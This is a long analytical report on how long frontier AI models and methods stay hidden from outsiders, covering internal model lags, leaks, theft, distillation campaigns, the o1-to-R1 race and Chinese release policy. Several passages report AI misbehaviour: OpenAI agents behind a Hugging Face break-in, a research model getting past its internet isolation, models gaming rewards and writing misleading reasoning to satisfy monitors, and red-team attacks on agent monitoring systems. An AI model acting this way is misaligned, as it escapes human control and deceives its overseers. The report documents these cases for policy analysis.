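| Claude 3.5 Opus | November 2024 | June 2024 (as a plan), November 2024 (as a trained model) | Anthropic, then a press report | Never | Anthropic, Bloomberg |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Late February 2026 | Late March 2026 | Press report after a website error | 7 April 2026, to partners only | Anthropic, Fortune, Big Technology |
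| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Press report | Not by 24 November | Wall Street Journal, Exame |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 November 2026 | Early November 2026 | Entry on a usage page | 17 November 2026 | Kiến Thức, Exame |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI's announcement | Not by 24 November | OpenAI, The Next Web |
| Research version of Claude | Mid-November 2026 | Mid-November 2026 | Alpöge's presentation | Not by 24 November | Freedom Bunker, Exame |
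| OpenAI model in the Hugging Face break-in | 11 July 2026 | Late July 2026 | OpenAI's admission after the incident | Unknown | Freedom Bunker |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | Not by 5 November | thezvi, The Indian Express |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August or September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | METR's study | Not by 5 November | The Indian Express |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September or October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | METR's study | Not by 5 November | The Indian Express |
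| Anthropic's "Unreleased 2022" | 2022 | 5 November 2026, or earlier | METR's study | Never | The Indian Express |

For several models, the first column of the table below gives only a date by which the model must have existed, so their lags are marked as minimums. The table leaves out Claude 3.5 Opus and the research version of Claude because their dates are too vague.

| Model | Disclosure lag | Release lag |
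|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 to 6 months | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 1 month | About 6 weeks to partners |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | At least 8 weeks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | At least 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | At least 7 weeks |
| OpenAI model in the Hugging Face break-in | At least 9 days | Unknown |
| Model 2 | Up to 2 months | At least 3 months |
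| Model 3 | 1 to 3 months | At least 1 month |
| Model 4 | Up to 2 months | Unknown |
| "Unreleased 2022" | Up to 4 years or more | Never released |

"Unreleased 2022", in the last row, may be a first version of Claude that outsiders had known about for years. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained that version in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research.

### Withheld or secret

A model is withheld if outsiders know about it but can't use it, and secret only while they don't know about it. By the end of November 2026, every model in the table was publicly known, and companies had announced or confirmed most of them. Even Models 3 and 4 became known with Anthropic's consent, since the company had the right to remove non-public information from METR's study and left them in.

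The model in the Hugging Face break-in is the clearest exception. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI might have revealed the model later anyway, but Hugging Face's disclosure left it little control over the timing.

A list of known models can't show how many others exist. METR's study is more useful than news reports for estimating this, because METR learned about Anthropic's models by working with the company's internal data. Of the three recent models METR named, Anthropic had described one in August, and the other two finished training later. That looks more like a delay of a few months than permanent secrecy, but the evidence comes from only one company, which had invited the inspection.

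Companies probably have many forgotten models like "Unreleased 2022", including failed experiments and early versions, but these matter little to rivals now. A rival would worry about a current model well ahead of anything the public knows about. METR looked for such a model in the spring of 2026.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. Each company confirmed that these were its best at the time. METR found that none of these models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones as of 19 May.

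This is the best evidence against a large hidden lead, with two qualifications. METR compared models from February and March with what the public knew in May, so a two-month lead could have disappeared by then. Also, "publicly documented" includes Claude Mythos Preview, which most people couldn't use, so most customers still faced a release lag in May even though the disclosure lag had ended.

METR also relied on the companies' word that they had shared their best models. Any company could have left the project without the public knowing, and all of them could redact information. METR says it avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central to its assessment. The study didn't cover xAI or any Chinese company.

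### The lead in months of progress

A model can be far ahead of its predecessor even when it has existed for only a few weeks. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on the company's capability index and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.7 points a year, so the 8-point jump represents roughly six months of progress at that rate. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only about six weeks when the company announced it. By this measure, the public, using Opus 4.6, was half a year behind the partners using Mythos Preview. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, about two months after the announcement.

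Model 2 was a much smaller step. thezvi puts it 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the same index, or about a month of progress. He suspects this understates its value, because Anthropic may not have taught the general skills that the index measures to a model meant for its own researchers.

The same release delay hides more progress when models improve faster. At 15.7 points a year, a company that releases each model three months late hides about 4 points of progress. At 1.9 times that rate, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic since October 2025, it hides about 7.5 points.

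METR's staff worked on that estimate from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 key staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. They attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR roughly estimated that share at 80%.

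*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that Anthropic's documentation for one of its public models reported an acceleration of about 1.7 times, and that the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders relying on the lower figure would have slightly underestimated the pace, but the difference is well within the margin of error, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

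The public can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret what they had seen.

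Better benchmark scores may also exaggerate what internal models can do in practice. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to data on internal use at OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter tasks than benchmark trends predict. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those trends. His criticism is weakest for Anthropic, which has published less such data. Still, it suggests that a hidden lead of six months on benchmarks could be worth less than six months of extra research.

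### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the companies had found the models hard or impossible to control in some tests.

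According to the sources, more capable models get better at earning high scores in reinforcement learning by breaking rules. Researchers used to catch this by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes left it out or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models in house or offer them only for certain uses, such as business, science and mathematics, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Some wanted to stop training new models, others thought they could solve the safety problems, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Neither company had decided to stop releasing models, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier.

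OpenAI replied that it had adopted stricter safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. In the replies as news outlets reported them, neither company disputed that the unreleased models were more capable.

The companies' other disclosures support parts of the account. On 18 November OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because an internal research model had got past the barriers isolating it from the internet. The mathematical results also show that unreleased models can solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The claim about deceptive reasoning is harder to check from outside, because it depends on internal tests.

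With this many sources, the account is unlikely to be invented, but the sources may not be representative. Someone who wants training to stop has more reason to call a reporter than someone who thinks the problems are manageable. "Far more capable" is also vague, and could describe a lead like Mythos Preview's in April or one several times larger.

Secrecy at these companies also looks weak by the standards of Grimes's leak model. Even if the two companies employed 20,000 people between them, two dozen sources would be 0.12% of the staff, about five times the highest yearly leak rate Grimes estimated. The comparison is rough, since some sources may not have been employees and none is known to have revealed a training method. It suggests that a worrying model would be harder for a company to hide than a useful technique.

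### Why hold a model back

Safety is the reason companies give most often, and the record supports it in some cases. OpenAI postponed the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which meant losing sales if the model was ready. The evidence is weaker when a model would have been hard to sell anyway. Big Technology asks whether the warnings about Mythos Preview were partly marketing, or covered for a shortage of computing power. Both could be true even if the danger was real, and later break-ins by AI agents make the danger easier to believe.

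Serving a large model can also be unprofitable. Suppose a new model needs five times as many chips per answer as the current one, and customers would pay three times as much. The company would then earn 40% less per chip by serving it. A few thousand employees need far fewer chips than millions of customers, so the same model could still be worth using in house.

A company that keeps a model in house also protects it from distillation, since rivals can't train on answers they never see. If the model speeds up research, only its owner benefits. Model 2 fits this motive best, because Anthropic restricted it to internal use while its researchers used AI heavily to build later models. Faster research also makes secret racing more advantageous than it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which omits this effect.

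Companies also have strong reasons to reveal their progress. Those that sell access need customers to know what is coming, or some will sign with a rival. Investors want evidence that spending on chips produces better models. Revealing progress can also bring credit and help with recruitment, as publishing research can.

A company can easily meet some of these demands in mathematics. A proof in Lean shows that the model and its users can produce the result, and anyone can check it without seeing the model or learning how the company trained it. Economic models of disclosure predict that companies will disclose what they have rather than stay silent if proving it costs nothing, and a Lean proof comes close to meeting that condition. But outsiders learn little from 722 successful manuscripts about how many problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power it used or how much people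 helped.

### What the law requires

In April 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the US federal government required no transparency from AI companies. Two states and the European Union have rules, but these mostly cover models that companies release.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Every three months, or on another schedule they agree to keep, they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those internal risks. The summaries are exempt from the state's open-records law. A company must publish a detailed report on a model only when it makes the model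 available to others.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and has a separate category for models that deceive their developers to escape controls. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might or might not count. The law protects some safety staff who report dangers to the authorities, but not employees who go to the press.

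New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it resembles the California law, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. It uses the same threshold for training compute and gives the public no general right to know which models a company uses internally.

According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold. An internal model trained as efficiently as those models would fall outside the main definition in both laws, however capable it was. As training methods improve, more of the models that the laws were written to cover will fall outside them.

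The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model will take more than that to train, which can be before training ends. But the law mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model used only in house, especially if the model helps to provide a service that the company sells.

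Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, including how they have used the model to develop or evaluate others. They normally send it when they bring the model to market, so the Office may learn about months of internal use only afterwards. The public sees at most a summary of the report. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

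Embedded evaluators could learn about internal models much earlier. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. METR had already placed people inside both companies for short projects. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and that employees of METR and Redwood Research, another research group, later did the same at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses in both exercises.

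The promises are voluntary and don't settle what evaluators may tell the public. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which was separate from the promises, shows how much those terms matter. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its conclusions relied on that evidence, but it couldn't publish the evidence itself. A government could act on a private report from such an evaluator, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would need at least a credible summary.

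If a company trained a very capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations, used it only for research and had no serious accident, the California and New York laws would not require it to report the model to anyone. In the EU, it might have to notify the Commission, if EU law covers internal models. No current rule clearly requires the company to tell the public that the model exists.

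## Leaks, departing staff and copying

Outsiders often learn about an internal model through a mistake, a source or theft. Accidents and press reports mostly reveal that a model exists and roughly what it can do, while staff who change jobs take knowledge of methods with them. A rival that trains on a model's answers can copy some of its abilities without learning how its developer built it.

### Accidents and press reports

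In March 2026, a draft announcement exposed Claude Mythos Preview. It was one of nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had left open to the public. Nolan (2026) traced the files to the company's website publishing system. According to Quartz, Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error" and closed access after a reporter got in touch. A spokesperson then confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the model was the most capable the company had built. Outsiders therefore learned that the model existed, and how capable Anthropic considered it, 12 days before the official announcement, but the reports didn't describe how Anthropic had trained it.

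Days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, 2026). Rivals could study the software that lets a model read files and run commands, but the code didn't include the model itself.

Model weights have also leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 an early version of one of Mistral's commercial models appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, which increased the number of people who could leak them.

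Reporters with inside sources mostly publish plans, delays and disputes, since few readers would follow a training recipe. A typical example is a November 2026 Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its unnamed sources said that the Chinese company Z.AI had designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters (weights) and had missed a November release date. They also said that Kimi K4, from the Beijing company Moonshot, might slip to the middle of 2027. A rival could plan around those dates but couldn't build either model from the article. The report also suggests that people close to Chinese developers talk to foreign journalists, as people close to American ones do.

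### Staff who join rivals

Researchers who change jobs may lawfully take their general skill and experience with them, but not their employer's trade secrets. Courts can enforce this rule most easily when someone has copied files.

In December 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski copied about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo. He soon left to start a company, which Uber bought. According to Waymo's lawsuit, a year later a supplier accidentally included Waymo on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's own design. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

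Elon Musk's company xAI has had more trouble making such a case. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok model. A month later it sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because it didn't show that OpenAI itself had obtained or used the secrets, but allowed xAI to file an amended version.

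Lawsuits probably reveal only a small part of the information that moves between companies. A researcher who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without leaving a download record. In 2025 Meta hired Trapit Bansal, one of the creators of OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, for its new superintelligence laboratory. Meta could benefit from his judgement about what to try next without seeing an OpenAI document.

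California makes it easy for staff to move to a competitor. Its courts have long refused to enforce non-compete agreements, which bar such moves, and since 2024 state law has forbidden employers to try to enforce them. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in California than in computer clusters in other states. Men in other Californian industries did not, so the law can be only part of the explanation. In Britain, where non-compete agreements can be enforceable, Google DeepMind has paid some departing staff to stay away from rivals for up to a year, Business Insider reported in April 2025. If methods spread within months, a researcher who has to wait a year will know few that rivals haven't already learned. Chinese authorities have gone further and restricted some researchers'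 foreign travel.

### Theft

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, the networking between them and the software that coordinates thousands of them, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He therefore took knowledge of how to build a system for training models, rather than a model's weights. While still at Google, he founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the company proposed in one document to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

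A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't prove that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

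The case is mainly evidence about Google's security at the time. If a disorganised thief could upload files for a year, a professional intelligence service could probably have taken more and left less of a trail, as Soviet spies did at Los Alamos. The case is poor evidence of Chinese state spying, and the convictions don't establish that anyone built anything from the files.

OpenAI kept a theft of details about its technology quiet for more than a year. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken the details from staff discussions, but hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, partly because they believed the hacker was a private individual. Hundreds of people could have known about the break-in for about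 15 months before it became news.

### Distillation

A company that protects its files can still lose some of its advantage through its product, because rivals can distil its model by training their own on the answers it gives. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

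In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted | Anthropic's basis for naming the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | Request data that led to specific researchers |
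| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, computer vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Request data and the timing of MiniMax's product plans |

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

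The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it, as AFP's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports. On 30 September OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide from users. It had begun in the first week of July, and the operators hadn't broken into any database. OpenAI tied a core group of them to Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*

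Moonshot credited K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's launch. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

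The 15-day argument shows that Moonshot didn't build all of K3 from Fable's answers, but Moonshot could still have copied something. Distilled answers are mostly useful in post-training, which can come after months of initial training. The 15-day count also starts too late, because Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June, then suspended access for almost three weeks because of American export controls (Xataka, 2026). But timing weakens part of the case against Moonshot too. The busiest days OpenAI described were 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3 came out, so anything the operators collected then could only have helped a later model.

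The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. This is some evidence that K3 was trained on Claude's output, but a model could also pick up the habit from ordinary web pages, which now contain a great deal of text written by Claude. The account data that Anthropic describes would be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't examine it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both gain if Washington restricts their competitors.

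### How much copying explains, and what slows it

Even a small set of copied answers can be useful. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would be negligible among the trillions of tokens in initial training, but its R1 model learned from only about 800,000 examples late in post-training. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a smaller case from November 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers also warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

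An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, citing engineering, algorithms and data as other causes. Anthropic argues that observers who don't know about the copying overestimate what Chinese laboratories can do by themselves, and so wrongly conclude that American limits on chip exports have failed. Anthropic has long supported those limits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound if the copying was extensive.

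Companies have responded by hiding their models' reasoning, checking customers more strictly and using programs that look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, normally rivals, also share information about attempts to copy their models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by iPress. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public may also have helped limit copying.

These defences seem to have had some effect. One of Reuters' sources said that they had contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5. Another said that they had slowed Moonshot, but that it had then begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. How easily developers can copy therefore depends on the least protected of several similar models, much as whether a shared secret stays secret depends on the group most willing to publish it.

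New American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November 2026 and will make it harder to tell how well the defences work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the defences to slow interim updates first and the new limits to affect the large training runs behind new flagships. If he is right, weak updates to existing Chinese models would suggest that the defences are working, while late flagships would mainly reflect the new limits.

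### Keeping employees quiet

OpenAI compartmented its work on o1, which was code-named Strawberry. Staff had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in shared offices, the Financial Times reported in July 2025. The company tightened its security further after DeepSeek's success. Compartmentation didn't keep the project's existence secret. Reuters had reported on a possible forerunner called Q* in November 2023 and described Strawberry from an internal document in July 2024. But the published reports gave only a general idea of the method, so compartmentation seems to have protected the technical details better than the project's existence.

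Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and companies enforce them. In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks, according to The Information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback.

OpenAI's exit terms went much further. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

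Those terms stayed secret for years because anyone who talked stood to lose a great deal under them, which fits Dentith's argument about the costs of exposing a conspiracy. They probably did little to keep methods from rivals, since ordinary confidentiality agreements already cover training techniques. But the ban on criticism kept warnings from the public by stopping former employees from saying that a company was reckless.

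Whistleblower laws can let a government learn about a hidden model without giving its methods to competitors. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can't be held liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But keeping a powerful model in house is usually legal, so an employee worried about one may have no violation to report. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would also protect staff who report serious dangers from AI even if no law has been broken. California's SB 53 already does this for some safety staff.

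### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model reasoned at length before answering, which made it far better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several of the same tests, and published its weights and a description of its training.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on OpenAI's Q* project |
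| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes the training algorithm that it later uses for R1 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of R1 with visible reasoning |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Moonshot describes a similar model, Kimi k1.5 |

OpenAI's announcement left out the details of its training method but revealed the general approach. OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason, and showed that scores rose steadily both with more training and with more time to think. The announcement also included several complete examples of the reasoning that OpenAI would hide from customers, so readers could see the model try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

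Knowing that something works can change what a rival does, even if the rival learns no technical details. Suppose a laboratory thinks a method has a 10% chance of working. A proper test would cost $10 million, and success would be worth $50 million. The expected return is $5 million, so the laboratory doesn't run the test. If a competitor's success raises the chance to 60%, the expected return becomes $30 million and the test is worthwhile. DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that o1 was the first model to improve results by lengthening its reasoning, so the announcement of o1 probably at least encouraged DeepSeek.

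The algorithm was DeepSeek's own. Its name is group relative policy optimisation, and DeepSeek had published it seven months before o1 came out. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each answer's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

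If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the others. This needs only a way to check final answers, so nobody has to supply examples of good reasoning.

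DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero that went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, with no copied chains of reasoning in that stage. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. That nearly matched the full o1, for which OpenAI had reported about 74%, and was well above the roughly 45% reported for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported that it had failed to get good results from two more elaborate techniques, a search through possible steps and a model that grades each step. After OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed what was possible, many outsiders had guessed that the model depended on something like these techniques, and some of them pursued the wrong methods.

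Moonshot published a similarly simple approach the same day. That two laboratories reached it at the same time suggests that any capable group that knew where to look could have found it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His remark is good evidence because he had little reason to flatter a competitor.

Copying may still have contributed. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. When Nature published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models. It said that the web pages used for its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had collected the pages by July 2024, before o1 existed. The finished R1, unlike R1-Zero, also learned from selected examples that DeepSeek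 didn't publish, so outsiders can't rule out that some came from OpenAI. Copied examples could have made R1's answers clearer or more reliable, but R1-Zero's scores suggest that the central method didn't depend on them.

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. If the press reports of November 2023 described an early form of the same method, OpenAI had it for at least 14 months before a rival matched it in public, including about ten months before o1-preview came out. Mansfield's survey found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within a similar period, 12 to 18 months. OpenAI was protected mostly by not showing that the method worked. Once DeepSeek had published its own method, the remaining secrecy gave little protection. Within days, a small team at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a number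 game for about $30 of computing.

### What the lag of open-weight models measures

Researchers also compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, because one case can't show how long methods usually stay exclusive. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the open models were about four months behind. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. The gap between o1-preview and R1 was also about four months.

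The lag is only indirect evidence about methods. An open model can reach the same score by a different method, by using more chips or by distilling a closed model. It can also do well on popular tests because its developer trained it for them, while being further behind on work that nobody measures. These distinctions matter to a company deciding whether a rival knows a particular secret, but may not matter to one that wants to know how long its market advantage will last.

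Both estimates also start from models that outsiders could test. Suppose that a closed developer has a capability in month 0 and releases it after a release lag of a months. An open-weight developer reaches the same capability in month T and takes b months to release its model. The measured lag is then

T + b − a,

while the real lead is T. If the measured lag is four months, the closed developer waits three months before release and the open one waits one, the real lead is six months.

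Now suppose the closed developer starts keeping each model in house for six months and nothing else changes. The measured lag would fall from four months to one. Open-weight models would seem to have almost caught up, although the closed developer's real lead would still be six months.

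## China and other countries

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so outsiders can examine their best work more closely than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The Chinese government has mostly let companies publish finished models while holding on to the people who build them. It has restricted AI researchers' travel and undone an American purchase of a start-up. It has also proposed export controls on weights and training methods.

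### What Chinese companies publish, and why

DeepSeek has been unusually open about its methods. In its December 2024 report on V3, the model from which it built R1, it disclosed the model's size, the amount of training text and the chip-hours used, and noted that its headline cost left out earlier research and trial runs. When Nature's reviewers examined the R1 paper the following year, DeepSeek added details about its data and the model's safety. The published version put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips, which American rules had kept from China since 2022, and had used them in preparatory work.

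Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba also release the weights of large models, which show how the models are structured. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the training data, the steps for preparing it and the training code stay private.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives several commercial reasons for releasing weights. Releases attract attention, which helps start-ups find investors and staff, and foreigners who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may later buy its cloud services. Chinese companies also have too few chips to serve many customers while training the next model, so they benefit when customers run the models themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast. According to Axios' *AI race splits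 in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), businesses were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

Openness also serves the government's foreign policy. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing at a conference in Shanghai that month, and promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation. Webster disagrees with some observers who took the speech as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk, because Xi's next point was about security and control, and the phrase about openness dates from a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed.

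Webster also infers that Chinese officials considered the risk of each major release of weights so far acceptable, because the government could stop any Chinese company from releasing them.

### Which companies have closed their best models

Alibaba has changed its approach to releasing models several times. In April 2026 it released three models that customers could use only through its own services. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI giants pivot toward proprietary models to drive revenue, performance* (2026) explains the change as a way to earn more from the models. Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, was also closed, while smaller models stayed open, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

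In August Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top tier that anyone could download. But the downloadable version handles only text, while paying customers can also give the model images, video and much longer inputs. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* adds that Alibaba had published no technical report on it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had closed its flagship again by November.

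| Developer | Strong models released in 2026 | Can outsiders download them? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | No |
| | Qwen3.8-Max (August) | Yes, in a reduced version |
| | Latest Qwen flagship (November) | No |
| ByteDance | Top language models; the video model Seedance 2.0 | No |
| Z.ai | GLM-5-Turbo | No |
| | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Yes |
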